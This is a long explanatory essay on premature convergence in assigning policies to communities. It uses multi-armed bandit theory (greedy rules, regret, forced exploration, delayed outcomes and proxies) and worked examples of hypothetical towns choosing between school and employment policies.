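# Premature convergence on one policy and the loss of comparison groups: lessons from bandit problems and evolutionary search

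## Policies as options and communities as trials

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a person chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the outcome of the option chosen each time. Statisticians first posed the problem for drug trials, and it is now a standard subject in machine learning. A government that assigns a curriculum or housing subsidy to each of its districts faces a version of it, because the government sees how a district does under the assigned policy but not how it would have done under another. The government converges prematurely if it settles every district on one policy before the results could have shown that another was better. The term "premature convergence" comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that searches for good solutions by selecting and recombining candidates from a population. There it describes a population that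 has become uniform too early.

### Twelve towns

In an imaginary case, an education authority runs the schools of twelve towns, each with 500 pupils in the year group that takes a reading test. Six towns get small-group tutoring and six get a longer school day. After one year, 58, 71, 66, 62, 69 and 64 percent of pupils reach the reading standard in the tutoring towns (an average of 65), compared with 60, 55, 70, 63, 57 and 67 percent in the longer-day towns (an average of 62). The authority then moves all twelve towns to tutoring.

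Tutoring did better by three points on average, but towns on the same policy differ by as much as 15. Suppose a longer day actually brings 66 percent of pupils to the standard on average, and tutoring 64. With this much variation between towns, the difference between two six-town averages has a standard error of about three points, so tutoring would still have the higher average in the first year about one time in four.

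In the second year, twelve towns report on tutoring and none on the longer day. Tutoring's running average drifts down from 65 towards its true value of 64. The longer day's average stays at 62, an unlucky first-year figure that no new result can correct. Since 64 is higher than 62, the authority concludes at every later review that the move was right. Each year it becomes more certain of what tutoring achieves, but it learns nothing more about the longer day.

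The allocator is whoever assigns the policies, whether a government, a federation acting together, or an AI. Each policy it can assign is an option, which bandit theory calls an arm. In the theory's terms, the allocator exploits when it assigns the option that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it assigns another option to learn from the result. A greedy rule always exploits. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the basic objection to such a rule: an algorithm that never leaves its first arm cannot detect that the second gives higher rewards.

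The authority did explore, since it ran a pilot. Textbooks call its procedure "explore-first", which means trying every option a fixed number of times and then committing to the winner. This is reliable only if the fixed number is large enough, and six towns for one year were too few for a true difference of two points. A greedy rule is slightly more flexible, because it would drop tutoring if tutoring's average ever fell below 62, but that hardly helps here. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, describe the standard example, in which each option gets a single trial, the better one happens to fail, the other succeeds, and the greedy rule never tries the better one again. They also prove that such traps are the common case.

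The remedy is forced exploration, which means assigning some communities to an apparently inferior option by rule. In this example, the longer day looks inferior at 62 percent but is the better policy. The authority might leave two of its twelve towns on the longer day, or set an exploration floor, which guarantees every option a minimum share of the towns each year.

Two quantities measure what a wrong choice costs. The gap is the difference in true average outcome between the best option and another one, here two points, or ten pupils per town per year. Regret adds up the gaps over all assignments. If μ(a) is the true average of option a, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the options assigned in successive rounds, then regret after T rounds is

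R(T) = T × μ(best) − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

In the first year, six towns use tutoring, and on average 60 fewer pupils reach the standard than if all twelve towns had used the other policy, which is the best possible assignment. All twelve towns then use tutoring for ten more years, which raises the average shortfall to 120 pupils a year. The total shortfall after eleven years, called the regret, is 1,260 pupils.

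Regret also includes the losses from exploration. If tutoring had truly been three points better, 30 pupils a year would have lost out because two towns stayed on the longer day. The economists Kasy and Sautmann, whose method *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) analyses, instead judge an experiment by its expected policy regret, which is how far, on average, the option the experimenter picks at the end falls short of the best one. That measure leaves out what people lose while the experiment runs. It suits a short pilot before a long rollout, but is a poor fit for an arrangement that keeps towns on a doubtful option for years.

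| In the bandit model | In policy | In the twelve towns |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Allocator | The education authority |
| Arm | Option | Tutoring, or a longer day |
| Round | One community under one option for one period | One town for one school year |
| Reward | Measured outcome | Share of pupils who reach the standard |
| Number of rounds, T | How long the choice matters, in community-periods | 132 town-years over eleven years |
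| Gap | Shortfall of an option against the best one | 2 points |
| Regret | Total shortfall over all assignments | 1,260 pupils |

Others have also framed policy choice as a bandit problem. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) models a policy maker as the player, who assigns subjects to treatments one after another and never observes how each would have fared under a different treatment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a practitioner guide from a research network on governance and politics, suggests that a programme which reaches regions one at a time lets its designers adjust after each region. A campaign to raise turnout in a single election can't be adjusted this way, because every outcome arrives on the same day.

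### Two losses

The table has no row for a comparison group, meaning communities that an allocator keeps on a different option at the same time so that the prevailing option can be compared with it. The basic model does not need such a group, but actual policy often does, because an allocator that moves everyone to one option can lose two separate things.

One loss from converging too early is the chance to find out what the abandoned option is worth. This happened to the longer day, which was not tried again after bad luck gave its first six results a low average. When the abandoned option is in fact the better one, dropping it is a learning failure.

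The other is the ability to explain a change. Suppose that in the fifth year the share of pupils who reach the standard falls from 64 to 58 percent across all twelve towns. The good tutors may have left, the test may have been harder, or influenza may have closed the schools for a month. With every town on tutoring, the authority cannot tell these explanations apart from the reading scores alone. If two towns had stayed on the longer day and fallen by five points in the same year, the authority could attribute most of the drop to something that affected every town and only about one point to tutoring. That inference would be shaky, since results from two towns are noisy and those towns might have had troubles of their own, but the authority would still learn more than it could from twelve towns with the same policy.

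Either loss can occur without the other. Suppose an authority ran both policies for ten years, in six towns each, and then moved every town to the better one. It would know the value of both policies well but would have no comparison group for next year's results. If it instead kept six towns on each policy permanently and never tried smaller classes, it would always have a comparison group but would never learn what smaller classes can do.

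Only the first loss exists in the simplest bandit problem because, as Slivkins states, each reward is assumed to be an independent draw from a distribution that depends on the option and not on the round. A result from round 3 is therefore as informative in round 3,000 as it was when it came in. Past trials of an option can fully replace a comparison group, so an allocator that has tried the longer day often enough can abandon it without harm.

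When outcomes change over time, averages that include earlier years can mislead. Suppose the two policies are equally effective, and under both, 60 percent of pupils reach the standard in the first year and 70 percent in the second, because the test got easier. The authority assigns six towns to each policy in the first year, then ten to tutoring and two to the longer day in the second. Pooled over both years, the average is 66.25 percent for tutoring's sixteen town-years and 62.5 percent for the longer day's eight. Tutoring seems almost four percentage points better only because more of its results come from the year with the easier test.

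EGAP warns of this distortion in trials that shift people towards the leading option while success rates are rising. Its guide advises allocating some subjects by a fixed scheme in every period, then weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of assignment. In the example, the weights bring both policies to 65 percent and remove the false difference. This works only because two towns were still on the longer day in the second year. If all twelve had switched, there would have been no second-year results for the longer day to weight.

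### Where the ideas come from

William R. Thompson, writing in the journal *Biometrika* in 1933, wanted to find the better of two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) summarises his proposal as giving the first drug to a share P of the next patients and the second drug to the rest, where P is the current probability that the first drug is better. If neither policy was favoured beforehand, the towns' first-year results give tutoring about an 84 percent chance of being the better policy, so Thompson's proportions would send ten towns to tutoring and keep two on the longer day. The modern version draws each assignment at random with those probabilities. Don Berry, a statistician who wrote a thesis on bandit problems, says in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012) that Thompson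 did not quite go that far.

Robbins (1952) posed the problem again in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, using two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. He apparently did not know of Thompson's papers, according to the historical survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019). Neither Thompson nor Robbins used the words "arm" or "bandit", which came in the 1950s after Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who had been studying how mice learn in a T-shaped maze, commissioned a two-lever machine to study the same kind of learning in people.

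Robbins measured a rule by how much a player loses per toss, in the long run, from not knowing which coin is better. Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose up to 50 cents a toss. Someone who stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most about 17 cents. Robbins then gave a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero for any pair of coins. Before play begins, the player reserves an endless but increasingly sparse list of tosses for each coin. On every other toss, the player uses whichever coin has the higher average so far. This is the earliest form of forced exploration. Both coins get unlimited trials, so their averages converge on their true probabilities of heads, and the reserved tosses become so rare that the average loss per toss they cause approaches zero.

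The same rule shows that an authority can avoid one of the two losses and still suffer the other. If it numbers the town-years in order, twelve to a year, and reserves the perfect squares (1, 4, 9 and so on) for tutoring and the number after each square for the longer day, the schedule satisfies Robbins's conditions. The authority would then eventually learn which policy is better, provided that the policies' effects do not drift. However, the eighth year, which covers town-years 85 to 96, contains no reserved number, and such years without a comparison group become more common over time. An exploration floor does not thin out in this way, but it keeps assigning some towns to the worse policy indefinitely.

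The link to evolutionary search goes back to John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the ones that score well and recombine their parts. Holland's book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1992, first published in 1975) has a chapter on the optimal allocation of trials. The chapter begins with the two-armed bandit and goes on to schemata, the patterns that candidate solutions share.

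March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, cites Holland and applies the argument to firms and other organizations. March argues that systems that only exploit are likely to end up "trapped in suboptimal stable equilibria". The returns from exploitation come soon and are easy to see, while those from exploration come late, are uncertain and often go to another part of the organization, so ordinary learning from experience favours exploitation. March's simulations also illustrate a problem similar to that of the twelve towns. An organization's official beliefs improve only when it learns from members who deviate from them, and fast conformity eliminates that deviation.

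### Where communities differ from slot machines

Few communities are available for testing policies. Robbins's guarantee concerns the long run of tosses, and a gambler can pull a lever thousands of times, but twelve towns yield only 120 town-years in a decade. The 500 pupils in a town are not 500 separate trials of a policy, because they share teachers, a budget and a local economy.

Communities also respond slowly to policies. In the textbook bandit problem, each reward arrives before the next choice, but a reading score takes a year and an effect on adult earnings takes decades. By then, the early results may be out of date.

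Communities affect one another, unlike the machines in a bandit problem, where pulling one lever leaves the others unchanged. Teachers change jobs, families move to the town with the better school, and councils copy their neighbours.

Exploration burdens present users mainly for the benefit of future ones, as Slivkins and colleagues observe of online platforms. When communities serve as trials, parents in a town that stays on the apparently inferior policy bear that burden, but they can object, vote or leave, which raises the question of whether anyone asked for their consent.

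## Theorems on rules that always pick the apparent best

### One trial each

Suppose option A succeeds 60 percent of the time and option B 50 percent, and an allocator tries each once before it follows a greedy rule. The probability that A fails and B succeeds in those first trials is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. In that case, A's average is 0. B's average can fall with later failures but never reach 0, because its first success stays in the count, so the greedy rule assigns B forever.

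The chance of ending up on B for good is higher than that. Both first trials can also fail, again with probability 0.20, and the rule then picks at random between two averages of zero until one option succeeds. B succeeds first in 5 cases out of 11, and A's average then stays at zero, so the rule never picks A again. The two routes together have a probability of about 29 percent. On either route, the allocator loses an average of a tenth of a success per round, so its expected regret after T rounds is at least about 0.029 × T. Bandit theorists call this linear regret and count it as failure, because a rule that learns should lose less and less per round. The regret of good algorithms grows only with the logarithm of T.

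A wide gap between two options makes the greedy rule less likely to get stuck on the worse one, but it still can. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives the example of two options that succeed 90 and 10 percent of the time. The greedy rule fails to find the better one with probability at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

More initial trials also make this trap less likely. If the allocator tries each option ten times, all ten trials of A fail in about one in 10,000 cases. A decent pilot does not solve the problem, however, because the allocator can still get stuck in other ways.

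### Failure after a longer pilot

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first general result on this. Its model is based on customers who read reviews. Agents arrive one at a time, see the results of all earlier choices, and pick one of two options, which then succeeds or fails. Each option has already been tried N₀ times before the first agent arrives. No agent chooses an option to benefit later agents. In policy terms, an agent could be a town that chooses based on published results, or a single assignment by an allocator that considers only the current case.

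An agent may value an option with n trials at any number within √(η/n) of its average, and picks the option with the higher value. The confidence parameter η (eta) sets how far the value may differ from the average. With η = 0, every agent follows the greedy rule. With η = 1, an agent may value an option that succeeded in half of 25 trials anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The model covers optimists, pessimists, people who give recent results more weight, people who choose partly at random, and any mixture of these.

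Banihashem and colleagues prove that, with probability at least e^(−O(η)), no agent ever chooses the better option, however many agents arrive. Here O(η) means at most a fixed multiple of η. The full bound also shows the role of the pilot:

p ≥ c₁ × √((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−c₂(η + N₀Δ²))

Δ is the gap, and c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants. Regret after T agents is at least Δ × p × T, so it grows linearly with T for any fixed η. The bound holds only when the pilot is large relative to η. A slightly weaker version covers smaller pilots, where a limited number of agents may try the better option before everyone abandons it.

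The proof combines two independent unlucky events. In the pilot, the better option's average is somewhat below the worse option's true success rate. After that, the worse option's running average never falls far below its own true rate. If the gap between the two averages always exceeds the agents' leeway, no agent has a reason to switch to the better option.

Both events are plausible. When the gap is smaller than about 1/√N₀, the size of the chance error in the pilot, the better option can easily finish the pilot behind. A running average also moves less with each new trial, so one that stays ahead early on will probably stay ahead forever. For the greedy rule and a small gap, the failure probability is therefore at least of the order of 1/√N₀. Making the pilot a hundred times as large lowers this bound only tenfold, whereas the chance that every trial of A fails shrinks exponentially with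 pilot size.

The same reasoning applies to the twelve towns, where tutoring looks better in the pilots about one time in four, although the longer school day is better. If results vary between towns according to a normal distribution, there is at least a 6 percent chance that a greedy authority never goes back to the longer day, even if it reviews the averages every year indefinitely. In the other cases where tutoring starts ahead, it eventually loses its lead.

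Marking down a policy because few towns have tried it does not help. An authority that does this is a pessimist in the model, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that pessimists of any degree have a failure probability of the same order as the greedy rule's.

Correct prior knowledge does not help enough either. Suppose an authority has well-founded expectations that a familiar policy will succeed 60 percent of the time and a new one 50 percent. It updates these expectations correctly by Bayes' rule and always assigns the policy with the higher expected success. Another theorem in the same paper shows that the probability that it never tries the new policy is at least 0.10, the difference between the two initial expectations.

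As results come in for the familiar policy, the expected difference between the two policies rises and falls, but its average over all possible histories stays at 0.10. In histories where the authority eventually tries the new policy, the difference has fallen to zero or below by then, so the remaining histories must account for the whole average of 0.10. Since the difference cannot exceed 1 in any of them, their total probability is at least 0.10. Unless the prior rules it out, the new policy is actually better in some of these histories.

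### What a few optimists can do

An optimist values each option at the top of its permitted range. Suppose A has succeeded in 4 of 10 trials and B in 500 of 1,000. With η = 1, an optimist values A at 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72 and B at 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.53, so picks A. If A's true success rate is 60 percent, its observed average will climb as optimists keep trying it, and agents who are not optimists will then switch to it too.

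Only a small fraction of the agents need to be optimists. If a fraction q are optimists and the rest behave in any way the model allows, regret is at most of the order of T × e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q, ignoring factors that depend on the gap. Ω(η) means at least a fixed multiple of η. Halving the share of optimists doubles the second term, which does not grow with T. The first term grows with T but shrinks exponentially as the optimists become more optimistic, so moderate optimists prevent much of the regret but not all of it. This term becomes negligible only when η grows with the logarithm of T, as it does in the standard algorithm UCB1.

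The result assumes that optimists keep appearing at random and that everyone sees their results. A federation whose councils choose their own policies and publish the outcomes might come close to meeting these assumptions, since some council is usually keen to try a policy that others have rejected. An allocator that assigns policies to every town by a single rule loses these experiments. It can replace them by adding a bonus for policies with few trials, or by forced exploration.

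### Councils that explore for themselves

Each agent in the 2023 model makes one decision, so it has nothing to gain from exploring. A council in office for four years can gain from exploring, because a good result in its first year can guide the other three. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether such self-interested agents explore enough in total. Each agent in its model controls a short episode of m rounds and plans it optimally for its own benefit, given everything earlier agents learned. Using an option carries a small cost, and an agent may skip a round.

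For any fixed episode length, collective learning still fails with positive probability, and expected regret is again linear. This holds whether agents care about the sum of their results, the best result or the worst.

Suppose a new policy has failed in its first five trials, while an established one has a long record of 50 percent success. A council that initially considered every success rate equally likely would now estimate the new policy's success rate at 1/7. If the council then used the new policy for three years and it succeeded every year, the estimate would rise only to 4/10. The established policy would still be the better choice for the fourth year, so a council with a four-year term has no reason to try the new one. Yet a policy with a true success rate of 60 percent would fail its first five trials about once in a hundred cases.

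A council with a ten-year term might try it, since nine straight successes would raise the estimate to 10/16. The proved lower bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as the episode gets longer, but how fast the actual probability falls is an open question. There are also exceptions where learning succeeds, such as when agents care only about their single best result, cannot skip rounds and break ties at random. After one success, such an agent is indifferent about what to do next, so it sometimes tries the other option.

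### Decoys

In all these models, results for one option carry no information about the other. An allocator often knows how the options' results are related, and this knowledge can keep a greedy rule from settling on an inferior option. Slivkins and colleagues determine exactly when it does so for any finite list of possible worlds, each of which assigns a true average to every option. The allocator knows the list but not which world is real. At each step, it finds the world that best fits the results so far and assigns the option that is best in that world.

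A problem is self-identifiable if learning the exact average of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. Suppose a national study shows that the better of the two school policies brings 66 percent of pupils to the standard, but not which policy that is. After some years of tutoring in every town, the authority knows that tutoring achieves 64 percent. If tutoring were the better policy, it would achieve 66 percent, so the authority switches to the longer day, despite its poor pilot.

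A decoy is a possible world in which an option that is actually inferior is the best one, with the same average as in reality. Without the national study, the twelve towns have a decoy. Tutoring achieves 64 percent in both worlds, but the longer day achieves 66 percent in reality and 62 percent in the decoy. While every town uses tutoring, an authority can't observe any difference between the two worlds.

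A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If we cannot tell from tutoring's true average that it is inferior, then tutoring has that same average and is the best policy in some possible world, which is by definition a decoy. Conversely, if a decoy exists, we cannot tell from tutoring's average that it is inferior. Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy rule has less than linear regret for any initial data if the problem is self-identifiable, and linear regret for some initial data, such as one trial of each option, if it is not.

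Few allocators have a benchmark like the national study. More often, they know only that similar options have similar effects, so a housing subsidy of 110 euros a month should work about as well as one of 100. That is too little, because a town that learns precisely what 100 euros achieves still cannot rule out that results get worse as the subsidy moves away from 100 in either direction, even if 300 euros would in fact do far better. Almost every problem with this structure has a decoy. The exceptions are so easy that any reasonable algorithm solves them, so the greedy rule deserves little credit for doing so.

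The existence of a decoy does not make failure likely. The proved lower bound on the probability of getting stuck is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where K is the number of options and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference, on any option, between the decoy and another possible world. With two options and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 200, and e^(−200) is practically zero. The true probability can be far higher, as in the example of A and B, where it is 20 percent. However, Banihashem and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that strong lower bounds exist only for two unrelated options.

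Linear regret also describes how regret grows over unlimited time. A one-in-a-million chance of a permanent mistake makes expected regret linear, but it would add almost nothing to expected regret over the 132 town-years of the school example. For a real allocator, the size of the failure probability matters more than whether it is above zero.

### Variety among communities

A policy that suits one town may not suit another. Suppose tutoring works better in towns where more pupils come from poor families, and the authority gives each town whichever policy it predicts will work better there. Poorer towns then get tutoring, and richer towns get the longer school day. The authority therefore keeps getting results for both policies without deliberately exploring.

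Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this can fully replace forced exploration. In their model each community has a list of characteristics X, and the expected outcome of each option is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights that differ between options. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires a number λ₀ > 0 such that, for every list of weights u,

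smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ × 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀

The condition requires that, however one scores communities by their characteristics, those with a score of zero or more are numerous and varied enough to reveal the effect of every characteristic. If u is the difference between the estimated weights of two options, each option looks better for at least a share λ₀/x² of communities, where x is the greatest possible length of X as a vector. This holds even when the estimates are badly wrong, so both options stay in use and new data correct the errors. With two options, the greedy rule's regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, the best possible rate.

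The greedy rule does not need much variety in the characteristics. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the characteristics and then add a little random noise to them. If all options share one set of weights, so that trying one gives information about the others, the greedy rule learns without any initial trials. If each option has its own weights, as tutoring and a longer day presumably would, the rule needs some initial trials of each. The number needed does not depend on T, but without them regret can be linear in T with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

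Communities surely vary, but they may not meet the assumptions of these theorems. Covariate diversity rules out one policy having a fixed advantage everywhere, since a large enough estimate of that advantage would lead the greedy rule to assign every town the same policy. The weighted-sum assumption also matters, because it lets an authority use results from poor towns to predict what tutoring would do in rich ones. Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy rule again fails on almost all problems if the authority knows only that similar towns respond similarly to similar policies. Jedor and colleagues doubt that the diversity assumption holds in many practical cases.

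The greedy rule has done better in experiments than these doubts suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which it had lower regret than a wide range of other bandit algorithms on more than 400.

The Greedy-First algorithm of Bastani and colleagues lets an authority start greedily without first deciding whether its towns are varied enough. The algorithm keeps checking whether each option still receives enough communities of different kinds, and starts to explore only if the check fails. Its regret grows at the best possible rate even without covariate diversity, and on average it explores less than standard algorithms do.

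An authority benefits from variety among towns only if it fits policies to local characteristics instead of setting one policy for the whole country. Even when variety keeps both policies in use, it produces a poor comparison group, because the towns with the longer day are the ones where a longer day looked better. If scores fell only in the tutoring towns, the cause might be tutoring or something that affects poor towns in general.

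### Many good options

A greedy rule can also do well when it has very many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with T rounds and at least √T options, whose true averages are drawn at random from a distribution that puts enough of them near the top. The greedy rule tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest observed average. If a mediocre option leads because of early luck, its average soon falls and the rule switches to another. With so many good options, one is likely to keep a high average from the start, and the rule stays with it once it gets there. The rule may never find the best option, but it loses little reward as a result.

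When outcomes are either success or failure, the greedy rule applied to a random selection of about √T options has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order. For other kinds of outcome, the proved bound on regret is higher but still less than linear. In simulations, the greedy rule beat standard algorithms, which used too many rounds on poor options.

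For the 132 town-years of the school example, √T is about 11.5, so a dozen policies would count as many. An authority is unlikely to have a dozen unrelated reading programmes nearly as good as the best one, but it might have a dozen levels of the same programme, such as different amounts of tutoring per week. Jedor and colleagues prove that a greedy rule's regret grows more slowly than T on an evenly spaced grid of levels, provided that results do not drop sharply near the best level. This result is compatible with the decoys among housing subsidies, because the grid gets finer as T grows, whereas Slivkins and colleagues keep the list of options fixed.

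The regret bound that Jedor and colleagues derive for the greedy rule does not guarantee that the rule will learn when the choice is between two or three distinct programmes. The bound contains the terms T × e^(−Nε²/2) and 3εT, where N is the number of options within ε of the best. If N stays fixed as T grows, at least one of these terms grows linearly with T for any choice of ε.

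## Theorems on late, changing and irreversible outcomes

### A fall in year 12

Twenty communities support school leavers through policy B, which pays for further study, and 70 percent of their residents under 35 have jobs. A two-year trial in a neighbouring country finds that policy A, which pays employers to hire people straight from school, immediately raises this share by three points. All twenty communities adopt A in year 3, and the share rises to 73 percent. The trial was too short to show that people who skip further study struggle when they later have to change jobs. From year 12, nine years after adoption, A leaves the share five points below the 70 percent that B would give. A recession in the same year lowers it by another four points, so the share falls from 73 to 61 percent.

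The authority sees only a fall of 12 points, which fits at least two explanations.

| Explanation | Effect of the recession | A compared with B in year 12 | Share in work if a community were on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A still helps | −12 points | 3 points better | 58 percent |
| A has become harmful | −4 points | 5 points worse | 66 percent |

Returning to B would lower the share by three points if the first explanation is right and raise it by five if the second is. Because every community is on A, the employment figures are the same under both explanations. Waiting for the recession to end doesn't show which is right. If the share recovers only to 65 percent, the cause could be lasting damage from the recession or the effect of A.

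If three communities had stayed on B, their share would have fallen from 70 to 66 percent, and the authority could have attributed four points of the 12-point fall under A to the recession and the other eight to A. If year-to-year changes vary between communities with a standard deviation of two points, the average change in three communities has a standard error of about 1.2 points, small enough to distinguish a fall of four points from a fall of 12.

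The three communities would not have exposed the harm sooner. From year 3 to year 11 they would have had fewer people in work than the others, and the authority would have seemed to be holding them back for no benefit. Staggered adoption could have given an earlier warning. If ten communities had adopted A in year 3 and the rest in year 5, the first ten would have experienced the harm two years before the others.

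### Waiting for results

To avoid being misled by A's early gain, the authority could judge each assignment by the share of people in work nine years later. Bandit theorists call this delayed feedback and measure the delay in rounds. With twenty communities, a nine-year delay leaves about 180 results outstanding at any time.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, prove that such a delay adds only a bounded cost if its length is unrelated to the outcome and each option's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They place an ordinary bandit rule inside an outer rule that manages the waiting. The outer rule keeps a queue of results for each option. When the inner rule calls for a trial of A, the outer rule passes on a result from A's queue. If that queue is empty, the outer rule keeps assigning A until a result arrives. An old result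 is as informative as a new one, so the inner rule works as if there were no delay. The only waste comes from assignments whose results are still outstanding:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the gap of option i, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of its results outstanding at once. With a gap of five points and 180 outstanding results, the extra loss is at most 900 points, equal to all twenty communities using the worse policy for nine years. This limit is the same whether the authority plans for 50 years or 500, but nine years is a large share of 50.

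The guarantee is weaker if outcomes can follow any pattern over time. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run a separate copy of the rule for each outstanding result, so each copy learns from only a fraction of the data. If regret without delay grows with √T, a delay of 180 rounds multiplies the bound on regret by about 13.

The cost of delay also depends on how a rule explores. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is the standard optimistic rule. It assigns the option with the highest value of

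average so far + √(2 log T / n)

where n is the number of results received. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, show that with K options and a fixed delay of d rounds, UCB can pay an extra cost of order K × d. It keeps assigning the most promising option while no result arrives to lower that option's value, and then does the same with the next. With five policies and a nine-year delay, an authority could spend up to 45 years this way.

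Successive elimination, by contrast, assigns all remaining options equally often. It drops an option once the top of that option's plausible range is below the bottom of another's. The authority would put four communities on each of the five policies and start getting results for all of them after nine years. The extra loss is of order d, however many options there are. In simulations with 20 options, UCB did better when there was no delay, but elimination did better once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

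Elimination doesn't need every result to arrive, either. If a share q of results arrives within d(q) rounds, elimination's regret is at most of the order of R/q + d(q), where R is the regret without delay. If half of the communities reported within two years and the rest never did, the authority's regret would be at most roughly twice the regret without delay, plus the regret added by a two-year delay.

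### When failures take longer to appear

That last result fails if the missing reports differ from those that arrive. Suppose an allocator tries each of two policies in 100 communities. The first succeeds in 50 and the second in 60. All results appear within a year, except that the first policy's failures take nine years to show. After one year, the first policy has 50 recorded results, all successes, and the second has 60 successes out of 100, so the worse policy looks better.

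Lancewicki and colleagues widen the confidence intervals to account for this. They calculate the bottom of an option's range by counting every missing result as a failure, and the top by counting every missing result as a success. They then add the usual margin for chance at both ends. Before that margin, the first policy's range is 50 to 100 percent, and the second policy's is a single value, 60 percent. The ranges overlap, so the allocator keeps using both policies.

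This caution takes time. With a gap of ten points, the proved bound on regret depends on how long 97.5 percent of results take to arrive. When delay and outcome are unrelated, it can depend on the time for only half of them to arrive. Much of this wait is unavoidable, because on some problems with that gap every rule has a loss proportional to the time 80 percent of results take to arrive.

Ignoring the bias can be far worse. In a simulation with three options, Lancewicki and colleagues delayed the successes of the best option and the failures of the others by 5,000 rounds. UCB chose the inferior options more often at first and never made up the loss. Ordinary elimination permanently eliminated the best option, so its regret grew linearly.

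An authority that applied the wider intervals to policy A would have treated all of A's nine-year outcomes as missing until year 12, so it would still have had half of its communities on B when the recession came.

### Early proxies for late outcomes

Few allocators will wait nine years for results, so most base their decisions on an early proxy, such as the share of people in work after one year. Even a delay of a few months can matter. In a trial of job-search help for refugees in Jordan, early results guided the allocation, but the main effects appeared later.

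Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, explain how a proxy can speed up prediction. Their example is a bookshop that wants to know whether customers will finish an ebook within 90 days and can see after one day how far they have read. The forecast has two parts:

P(late outcome | option) = Σ P(late outcome | proxy) × P(proxy | option)

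The sum runs over all values of the proxy. The shop can estimate the first part from older books, and it learns the second part within a day for each new book. The bound on the forecaster's regret therefore grows with the sum of the delay and the number of books, whereas for a forecaster that ignores the proxy, it can grow with their product.

The formula relies on the surrogacy assumption that the option affects the late outcome only through the proxy. Policy A violates this assumption. Suppose that in past records, communities with employment three points higher at the start usually had employment two points higher nine years later. The formula would then predict a late gain of two points from A, but A causes a loss of five because it also reduces further study, which first-year employment does not capture.

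When Mann and colleagues replaced the proxy with random noise in simulations, their forecaster had large regret in most cases. When the proxy was informative 75 percent of the time, the forecaster could still beat one that used only late outcomes. They also propose a version that corrects its forecasts for each item as that item's late outcomes arrive. For policy A, the first correction would come in year 12.

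A proxy can correlate strongly with the outcome across people and still rank the options wrongly. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, demonstrate this with artificial data in which the proxy equals the late outcome plus some noise and a bonus that is largest for the worst option. The correlation across individual people is 0.77, yet the proxy ranks the options in exactly the reverse of their true order. A rule that maximises the proxy therefore picks the worst option and does 50 percent worse than random choice. Policy A could produce the same pattern, since people who have a job this year are more likely to have one in nine years, whichever policy they live under.

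Lee and colleagues recommend comparing each option's average proxy with its average late outcome before trusting the proxy. An authority can do this only if it has kept several options in use long enough to see their late outcomes. Even then, a handful of options may be too few to show whether the proxy is reliable. In Lee and colleagues' own system for sending phone notifications, the rank correlation between the two averages was −0.80 across five messages, but with so few messages even its sign was uncertain.

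A less risky approach is to treat early results as imperfect evidence. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Spotify uses to recommend new podcasts. The system tries to find shows that listeners will still play over the following 60 days. A statistical model, trained on the full histories of older shows, updates its forecast for each new show every day and tracks how uncertain that forecast is. The system keeps trying shows that might still turn out well, which guards against premature convergence. In a large randomised comparison, it outperformed a system that did not use the gradually arriving results.

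Spotify has many older shows to learn from, whereas an authority may have only a few past policies with nine-year records. If none of those policies produced an early gain followed by a late loss, the model would have no basis for predicting that pattern for A. The model could still help if warning signs appeared, such as wages falling from year 8.

### Effects that change over time

An authority that looks only at annual figures cannot distinguish A's late harm from a sudden change in A's value. Averages over all years respond slowly to such a change. B's last recorded figure is 70 percent, from years 1 and 2. After the fall in year 12, A's average is still 71.8 percent, because it includes nine good years and only one bad one. If the share recovers to 65 percent in year 13 and stays there, A's average does not drop below 70 until year 16. A greedy authority would stay with A until then,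 and each community would have lost 25 points since year 12.

If the authority used only the latest figure for each policy, it would return to B in year 13, because 61 is less than 70. But B's 70 percent dates from before the recession. If the recession caused the whole fall, B would have been at 58 percent in year 12, and returning to it would be a mistake.

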